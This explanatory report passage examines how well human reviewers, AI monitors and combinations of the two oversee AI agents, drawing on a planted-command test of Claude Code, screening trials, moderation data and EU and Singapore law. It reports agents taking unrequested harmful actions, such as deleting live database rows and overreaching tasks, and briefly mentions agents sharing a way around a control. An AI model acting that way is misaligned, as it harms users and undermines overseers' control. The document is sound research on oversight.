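A convincing test would compare human reviewers alone, a monitor alone and the two together, with stated rules for who can overrule whom. It would measure harm, such as money lost, files destroyed or days a clinic went without oxygen, including harm caused by wrongly blocking an agent's actions. The number of alerts and the rate of agreement between reviewers are poor substitutes, because a monitor can raise many false alerts and two reviewers can agree on a mistake.

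Reviewers' confidence is an unreliable sign of how many defects they catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The reviewers ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They caught far more defects in some tasks than in others, yet felt equally confident in all of them.

The test should randomly assign whole teams or companies instead of single actions, because how one action is handled affects others. A reviewer who has just read fifty alerts may treat the next one differently, and an agent that is refused may try another route.

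A test for ordinary harm could be short. In the table, the monitor alone lets through one harmful action per 10,000 actions, and the monitor followed by a person lets through 2.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 92,000 actions, or nine days' work, under each arrangement. If only one harmful action in a thousand is serious, the same test for serious harm would need about 25 years' work under each arrangement. Researchers can save time by planting dangerous actions and counting how many each arrangement blocks, though this measures blocks instead of harm.

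### Planted commands in Claude Code

Anthropic reported a large test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

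The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so letting either one block a command would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

The testers' reviews added little for the time they took. If each session had contained fifty requests, the testers would have read more than 52,000 requests to catch six more dangers. Every session also contained a planted danger, which real sessions rarely do.

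Giving testers the final decision on commands that auto mode flagged would have been much worse, because only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both blocked would have been stopped. This assumes that testers treat a flagged command like any other request. People might look harder at a command that comes with a warning, but the study didn't test that.

The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, where their review was most needed. They blocked only 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands it caught. If the 1,053 cases were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 200 studies. The commands that auto mode misclassified as harmless probably looked harmless to the testers too.

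Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Some of the decline could reflect differences between testers who got through many requests and those who didn't, though the decline fits what researchers know about approval fatigue.

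Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the results to justify making auto mode the default. It reports that customers on its team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Outsiders can check the arithmetic from the counts in the report, but not the choice of commands. The report gives no false alarm rate for the testers, even though a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

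The setting probably made people look worse than they are. The testers were working on unfamiliar code that wasn't theirs, and might reasonably have assumed that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. A programmer who sees a command to delete their own database has more reason to stop.

The danger was also visible in the command itself. Auto mode did far worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, where the right answer depended on which jobs or files belonged to the user, something the user often knows. No one tested people on those requests, so the gap between 89% and 13.6% may not hold for harm that depends on what the user knows. The comparison also has little bearing on the railing company's oxygen contract, since none of the planted commands was an ethical dilemma.

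### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real use, which is closer to what a convincing test would measure. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleted rows in a live database.

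Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, both figures are shares of *flagged* sessions. If Anthropic's systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm is more common in auto mode sessions overall. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often because they run longer and contain more actions, or less often because the monitor prevents many of the actions that get sessions flagged.

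Users also chose their own mode, and those who switched to auto mode before it became the default may have been more experienced or may have given the agent safer work. Manual approval also often involved little reviewing. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had created a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval request, and 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Auto mode does not apply the broadest of these rules. Part of its advantage may therefore come from removing these exemptions, which a company could do without a monitor.

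The grading could also bias the comparison in favour of auto mode. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March came from wrongly assuming that the user had consented. A grading model with the same tendency would mark such actions as requested and leave them out of the count, yet auto mode's remaining harm would come largely from these mistakes. People could check for this bias fairly easily by grading a random sample without knowing which mode was used.

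Users approve 97% of permission requests for single commands but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The approval rate alone proves little, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand was harmful. The difference between the responses to plans and commands is more useful because it suggests that people still engage with a decision when it is large enough to understand and comes up rarely. But a user may reject a safe plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans.

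Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, a form of divided oversight in which the stakes determine what people review. The advice may be right, but the study doesn't directly support it, because each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary requests, rather than in a short queue of serious ones.

### A three-way test with everyday tasks

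*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* comes closer to the comparison that matters. It divided 113 people without professional software backgrounds into three groups. The first group approved every action themselves, the second relied on a model that reviewed each action, and the third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule allowed the action, forbade it or left the decision to the participant. All three groups supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

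People who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, and the model blocked about 54%. The rules, which split the cases between software and people, blocked about 40%. That was 20.1 percentage points worse than people alone (95% interval 8.1–32.1) and 14.5 points worse than the model (3.2–25.8). The split cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but it didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included.

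The shortfall under divided oversight came mainly from human reviewers' decisions on the cases they received. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, only 15 ran automatically, and people approved the other 133. If those reviewers had approved overreaching actions at the same rate as reviewers who saw every action, about 39% of overreaching actions would have gone ahead, almost exactly the rate without a split.

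They also received most of them, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. A company that writes its own routing rule could make firmer choices. The experiment used scripted actions and no real money, so, like Anthropic's test with planted commands, it measured how many actions were blocked, not how much harm was prevented. It still suggests that a sensible-looking split can do worse than either part alone.

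Combining people and software should help most when they fail on different things. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found some sign of this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a study of 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are deceptive designs such as a pre-ticked box that shares the customer's data. People fell for these through habit and mental shortcuts. Agents often failed to notice them, or noticed them but put finishing the task first.

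In Tang and colleagues' study, people who watched an agent and could take over avoided more of the traps, but still fell for some. Supervising was also mentally tiring and narrowed their attention. The study did not include an automated monitor, so it supports human supervision over no supervision but doesn't show whether software would have done better.

### Breast screening with AI triage

Medicine has the strongest evidence that software can decide how much human attention a case gets. This evidence is indirect for AI agents, but it comes from a randomised trial that measured something close to harm. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read it and marked suspicious areas for them.

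*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a much better measure than the number of alerts because it includes the cases that everyone missed.

| Outcome | AI triage | Standard double reading |
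|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Invasive interval cancers** | 75 | 89 |
| **Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared)** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether the interval cancer rate with AI triage was no more than 20% higher. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI triage narrowly met that standard. The trial shows that radiologists could do less reading without a large increase in missed cancers, but not that AI triage reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

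The sensitivity result looks more impressive but needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. The AI group therefore had about 75 more detections but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. Finding them early may still help, but counting only detections would have made the benefit look larger than the difference in interval cancers suggests.

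Rare harm also takes a long time to measure. After the first 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, that difference was still not statistically significant (p = 0.052).

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In the Spanish trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), software declared low-risk examinations normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The Spanish trial fully divided oversight, since software decided some cases and people decided the others.

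The 31,301 women in the Spanish trial had their images read both with AI triage and by two radiologists in the standard way, so researchers could compare the methods on the same images. AI triage cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which did not meet the trial's standard for that outcome. Because every woman also had the standard reading, the trial can't show how many of those cleared by the software would later have become ill if no radiologist had read their images.

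### When the machine is the stronger partner

Radiologists are good at reading mammograms, but a reviewer may be much weaker than the monitor. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. For each result they calculated Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

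On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Combining them did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In the same experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

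Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers about generative AI. As in the earlier work, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and removing outliers shrinks it to −0.20. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents could have affected the numbers, though the agreement with the earlier work is reassuring.

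The railing company should therefore test its reviewers and its monitor separately before letting either make the final decision. If the monitor is much better at spotting false invoices, a clerk who can overrule it will probably make things worse. The clerk may still help with facts the monitor lacks, such as whether the supplier has really changed banks.

These averages are limited evidence about dividing cases between people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the labour, but this comparison was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Most of the studies also measured accuracy,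 speed or quality, without giving more weight to mistakes that do more harm.

### Platforms that changed the balance

Online platforms have shifted work between software and staff several times, and some published the results. This evidence is also indirect, and most of it comes from the platforms themselves.

Automated removal can reduce harm compared with doing nothing. Horta Ribeiro (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just above the software's threshold for action with those just below it, which should otherwise be very similar. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even by other people. Hiding a comment had little effect. The study counted only hidden or deleted comments as later rule-breaking, so it would miss any harm the moderation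 system missed.

YouTube provided a rough test of relying more on software when the pandemic reduced its review staff in 2020. It chose to remove too much rather than leave more harmful videos online, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Removals roughly doubled and appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube restored 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice as Many Videos After Switch to AI Moderation* reports that the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube later brought human moderators back.

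So the shift clearly increased wrongful removals. It is harder to tell how many there were, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Restored videos made up about 1.5% of all removed videos, which is the minimum share that was wrongly removed. The removal figures also don't measure how much harmful video people still watched.

Counting successful appeals can be even more misleading, because software can appear to make no mistakes when there are no appeals. The digital-rights group EFF reports that Instagram users appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020. In the second quarter, with reviewers largely unavailable, there were no appeals, although Instagram still removed more than 380,000 such posts.

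Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction in 2025. It turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence threshold for others, and sometimes added more layers of review before removing a post. For less severe violations, it relied more on users' reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that wrongful enforcement in the United States had fallen by about half, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75%.

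Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks its rules. This is a much closer measure of harm than a count of removals. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta calls both increases small, but the second is more than a third when measured from the midpoint of the earlier range. Meta attributes this partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

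SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that mistakes fell partly because the platform looked for fewer violations, not necessarily because it became safer. That seems right, since a system that removes less content will make fewer wrongful removals even if its decisions are no more accurate.

More recently, software may have reduced harm. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with lowering the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. About 9% of removals on Facebook were mistakes.

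But changes in how reviewers label content can shift measured prevalence by as much as that improvement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which altered how they labelled the samples. Meta also announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If the software that measures harm misses the same harmful content as the software that removes it, a fall in measured harm may be very weak evidence that actual harm has fallen.

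### Which lessons carry over to agents

Screening and moderation resemble the oversight of agents in some respects and differ in others:

| Feature | Breast screening | Platform moderation | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm is rare** | Yes | Yes, as a share of what people see | Probably, in routine work |
| **Software can sort cases by risk** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the risk is visible in the records |
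| **People agree on the right answer** | Mostly, after tests and follow-up | Partly | On payments, but not on dilemmas |
| **One case affects others** | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| **Someone adapts to the checks** | No | Yes | Yes |

Breast cancer screening is a useful comparison because harm is rare there too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most without signs of cancer, much as a clerk reviews a queue of mostly harmless payments. The MASAI trial shows that people can accomplish more with the same attention when software directs more of it to the riskier cases, and the same should be true of invoices.

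The comparison with mammogram screening is weaker where people can adapt to the triage rules. Giving some mammograms only one reader doesn't change the tumours, but a fraudster who learns that orders under $5,000 go unread will send an invoice for $4,900. The company can limit this by reading a random sample of the orders rated low-risk and keeping the thresholds secret from suppliers.

Cases in screening are also nearly independent, so an error on one mammogram doesn't affect the others. Agents can share a bad instruction or a way to get around a control, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, and one mistake may appear in hundreds of actions. A trial of 100,000 agent actions could therefore provide much less information than a trial of 100,000 women. Moderation is a better guide to how cases affect each other, since deleting one comment changed what other people wrote below it.

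The largest difference is whether ground truth is available. MASAI could count missed cancers because most of them eventually became apparent, but no later event will show whether the oxygen switch was wrong.

### No trial on ethical dilemmas

No published trial appears to have sent AI agents' ethical dilemmas to people and measured whether anyone was better off as a result. The closest work tests parts of the process. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* had doctors comment on triage questions whose correct answers were fixed in advance, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models would hand over dilemmas about self-driving cars.

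The second experiment at least suggests that handing decisions over to people would change some of them. Without a hint about accuracy, the six models in that test predicted people's choices correctly in 40–71% of the dilemmas. If they had acted on their own predictions, they would often have done something people would not have chosen. But the experiment measured the models' willingness to escalate, and a decision that matches people's preferences isn't necessarily less harmful.

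Researchers could run a trial without first settling what the company owes the clinic. Several companies could randomly assign supply contracts that are about to end to one of two groups. In one group, the companies' agents would proceed as usual. In the other, a manager would receive each case with a list of outsiders who depend on the contract. Researchers would then count how many outsiders lost a supply without warning, and for how long. People who disagree about the company's duty could still agree that the clinic went nine days without oxygen. Researchers could also add up what the companies paid to prevent such losses, including discounts they gave up.

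If half of such endings left an outsider without supplies under the usual system, and review by a manager cut this to 30%, the trial would need about 90 endings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with twenty such endings a year would need about nine years to run the trial alone, but nine companies of that size could complete it together in about a year.

The comparison group poses a harder problem. To count the harm fairly, researchers have to identify the dependent outsiders in both groups, but once they know that a clinic is about to lose its oxygen, they can hardly withhold a warning. They could warn every outsider in advance and vary only who makes the decision, which would protect the clinics but would not measure the benefit of noticing them in the first place. Alternatively, the companies could introduce the review at different, randomly chosen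 times, and researchers could check earlier contracts to see who lost supplies before the review began.

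## What does the law require of the human part, and who is responsible?

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision even if a monitor would make fewer mistakes alone. The European Union has three such rules. The AI Act applies while a system is running, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the decision itself, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to complaints afterwards. Suppose the railing company is in the EU and uses an agent to filter job applications from welders, in addition to its purchasing agents.

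### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 sets out what human oversight must make possible, but it covers only "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Recruitment is also on the list, so the agent that filters welders' applications is high-risk. The purchasing agents almost certainly aren't, although one of their decisions could leave a clinic without oxygen.

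The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
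- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The railing company would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

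The requirement about automation bias is modest. A reviewer can know about the bias and still approve nearly everything, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. But the word "effectively" gives a regulator some room to ask for evidence.

### Is a person on call enough?

If Tomašev and colleagues' three-tier design for markets were applied to recruitment, a monitor would flag odd rejections, an automated adjudicator would hold them, and an on-call personnel officer would decide.

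Article 14 requires a person to approve each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This suggests that having a person on call can be enough for other systems. The officer could override the flagged rejections, and the hold would give her time to do it.

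The harder requirement is noticing when the system behaves abnormally. Suppose the agent rejects, with high confidence, every welder who has taken two years off to look after a child, and the monitor doesn't flag these rejections. An officer who sees only flagged cases will never find out. To oversee the agent effectively, she would also need access to the unflagged rejections, a regular random sample of them, and the authority to stop the agent. A three-tier design with these additions could plausibly satisfy Article 14, but one that offers only a phone number probably could not. Courts have not settled the question because the duty doesn't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

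### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

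A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign each decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked how the score had been calculated, but SCHUFA refused to give details, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions.

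The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

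The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when one company both runs the monitor and employs the reviewer. But its reasoning casts doubt on whether human review is enough when the reviewer nearly always agrees with the software. The EU's data protection authorities also say in their guidance that token review is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information.

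Neither the Court nor the guidance sets a minimum rate of disagreement. If the personnel officer overturns 2 of the agent's 200 rejections, she may be approving them by habit, or the agent may be very accurate. Planted cases can help distinguish the two. Suppose the company adds ten invented applications from good welders, each wrongly scored low and rejected. If the officer overturns eight of these rejections, her low rate of disagreement probably reflects the agent's accuracy. If she overturns none, the company would find it hard to argue that she makes the decisions.

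Article 22 also applies to each decision separately. If people review only the flagged rejections, software alone decides the others, and careful review of the flagged cases does not help those applicants. The company must therefore either send every rejection to a person or rely on one of the exceptions and offer human intervention on request.

### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post or suspend an account using software alone. But Article 20 requires all platforms except small ones to give the people affected at least six months to complain. The platform must decide those complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Software may presumably still sort the complaints and draft replies.

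Suppose the railing company's sales agent lists spiked railings on an online marketplace, and the marketplace's monitor classifies them as a weapon and removes the listing. No person has to review the case until the company complains. This saves reviewers' time because the people affected choose which cases are worth reviewing, but it misses people who never complain, like most of the creators whose videos YouTube removed in 2020.

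A requirement for human involvement also leaves open which human decides. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a video of a Pakistani politician who called for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's software flagged it 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One reviewer found a violation and another found none. Policy experts then decided that the video could stay, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed. If Meta had used only one reviewer, the outcome would have depended on which reviewer got the case.

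The three EU rules would treat the company's cases as follows:

| Flagged action | AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | GDPR, Article 22 | DSA, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switch of oxygen supplier** | No | No | No |
| **Payment to new bank details** | No | Only if refusal seriously affects an individual, such as a sole trader | No |
| **Rejection of a welder's application** | Yes | Yes, unless a person is meaningfully involved | No |
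| **Removal of the railing listing** | Probably not | Probably not, since the seller is a company | Yes, once the company complains |

The ethical dilemma is the only case that none of them covers, because the clinic is an organisation, the switch doesn't depend on anyone's personal data, and no platform is involved.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore has gone further in writing guidance specifically for agents, though most of it is not binding. IMDA recommends requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent does something unusual, or the user has asked to be consulted. Its examples of high stakes include final decisions in healthcare or law and actions that may trigger liability. For high-risk actions, a company can require reviewers to justify each approval or refusal in writing.

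IMDA also suggests that companies audit their reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an action, how long they take, and whether anyone's pattern of decisions differs sharply from the rest. These records would also give a company some evidence about whether its reviewers were meaningfully involved in the GDPR's sense. If nobody can reach a supervisor, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. This works better for doubtful payments than for oxygen deliveries, where a refusal could endanger patients.

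One of IMDA's case studies shows how hard it is to match approvals to risk. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, a user's approval for editing files lasts only for that session. Approval for a system command is permanent for the project or command, although a command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly makes up for this with a monitor that prompts the user for approval again when a kind of command they have already approved looks suspicious.

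In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework developed with banks and financial technology companies. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the agent first submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software then confirms the agent's identity, checks the action against the institution's rules, and either refuses it, sends it to a person, carries it out automatically, or "observes" it. According to Fintech News Singapore, an "observed" action goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring. A log that nobody can alter undetected records each decision.

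SAFR gives banks a way to send cases to people, but largely leaves each bank to decide which cases to send. The rules come from regulation, the bank's own policies, product terms and customers' instructions. One bank could therefore have a person review every payment to a new account, while another only observes such payments. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

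MAS does set such expectations in separate guidelines for all AI used in finance, published in October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, and that MAS expects human oversight as one of the controls. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more specific guidance.

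The Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for financial regulation, published non-binding guidance the same month. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the earlier draft gave the example of transactions above a certain amount.

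### British and American rules

Since February 2026, British law has allowed more automated decisions than the GDPR does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Companies can make most significant decisions this way, but face tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

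The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 14, but some states have narrower rules. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary for a health insurer in California. Software may only assist them. The rule is stricter than the GDPR for these denials, and it is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on a monitor's estimate of risk.

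In January 2027, California's privacy regulations will add wider duties for companies that use automated technology in place of people to make significant decisions, including hiring. A company can avoid these duties by involving a person who knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

### Does a reviewer protect people or take the blame?

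All these rules assume that adding a person makes a decision safer or fairer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can instead take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. In her analogy, that person protects the system and its makers the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Early blame fell on the operators, but a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

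In a less clear-cut case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its weak supervision of drivers whose job was to watch a car that rarely needed them to intervene.

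The railing company could easily treat its purchasing manager the same way. Even if the alert about the oxygen contract includes only a 12% lower price, the record will show that the manager approved the switch.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable to use, since somebody is supposedly checking them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

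His evidence concerns governments and predates today's agents, but the demand for proof is reasonable for companies too. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, a result that would do little to justify running an agent that needs close supervision.

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. Vargas Penagos summarises work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who say its other purposes include giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, establishing accountability and slowing a system down. A rejected welder who knows which person made the decision can call her, explain the two-year gap and ask her to reconsider. She may help him even if she is no better than the software at judging welders.

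This reply works only if the named person can be reached and can change the result. It also doesn't justify making that person pay for mistakes. Vargas Penagos reports that Griffin and Stallman, writing about the DSA, see no need to include a person just for accountability, because the law already holds platforms liable. They also doubt that moderators working under poor conditions can do much for anyone's dignity. The railing company could let its manager explain and reverse decisions while the company pays for the mistakes.

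### Who should pay for a mistake?

An AI agent can't be responsible. The law of agency governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Kolt uses it to analyse the problems that AI agents cause, but the standard American statement of that law defines agency as a relationship between persons, and software isn't a person. The Financial Stability Board has dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", partly because agents do not reason like people. The parties who could be responsible are therefore the reviewer, the company that uses the agents (the deployer) and the supplier of the monitor.

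Making reviewers pay for losses would encourage attention, but also needless refusals. For example, if wrongly allowing an action costs the company 100 and wrongly refusing one costs it 20, the company does best when the reviewer refuses actions with more than a 17% chance of being harmful. If the reviewer has to pay the 100, but a wrong refusal brings them only complaints from colleagues, equivalent to losing 1, they do best to refuse anything above about 1%. Few reviewers could pay for a serious loss anyway, and reviewers usually don't choose the queue length or the wording of the alerts.

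The deployer does control those things, which is the main reason to hold it responsible, and most of the rules already do. Fines under the AI Act fall on organisations such as providers and deployers rather than on employees who review cases, and the GDPR places responsibility mainly on the organisation that decides how to use the data. In Singapore, financial institutions remain accountable even for AI that someone else built or runs, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

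However, a deployer may know little about the monitor it has bought. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the knowledge gaps between the companies that develop models, those that build systems from them and those that use them. Stronger companies can also use contracts to shift the risk to others. An opinion piece in The Business Times, *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, reports that some banks are changing their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do.

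The supplier knows the monitor best and can fix a fault for all its customers at once. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or damage to private property, so the railing company couldn't use the directive to recover money lost to a false invoice. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

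If suppliers are liable only for the harm that their monitor fails to flag, they can have an incentive to make it flag too much. In the earlier example, the more sensitive monitor missed less but raised more alerts than the reviewer could read. The supplier would prefer that monitor because it would pay less, even though the company would suffer more harm.

A better contract would divide the cost according to what each party controls. The supplier could guarantee a maximum miss rate and a maximum false alarm rate on test cases that the company chooses, and pay if the monitor does worse. The company would pay for losses from unread alerts, poor routing rules and honest mistakes by its reviewers. Reviewers would be personally responsible only for serious misconduct, such as approving a payment for a bribe.

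Such a contract would protect the company better than the clinic. If the oxygen contract runs out, the clinic probably has no legal claim against the manager, the company or the monitor's supplier, so liability gives none of them a reason to watch for the lapse. The clinic would be safer if its arrangement with the railing company required sixty days' notice before the deliveries stopped. The company's software could then treat the notice as a condition of switching suppliers, just as it treats the approved list as a condition of payment.
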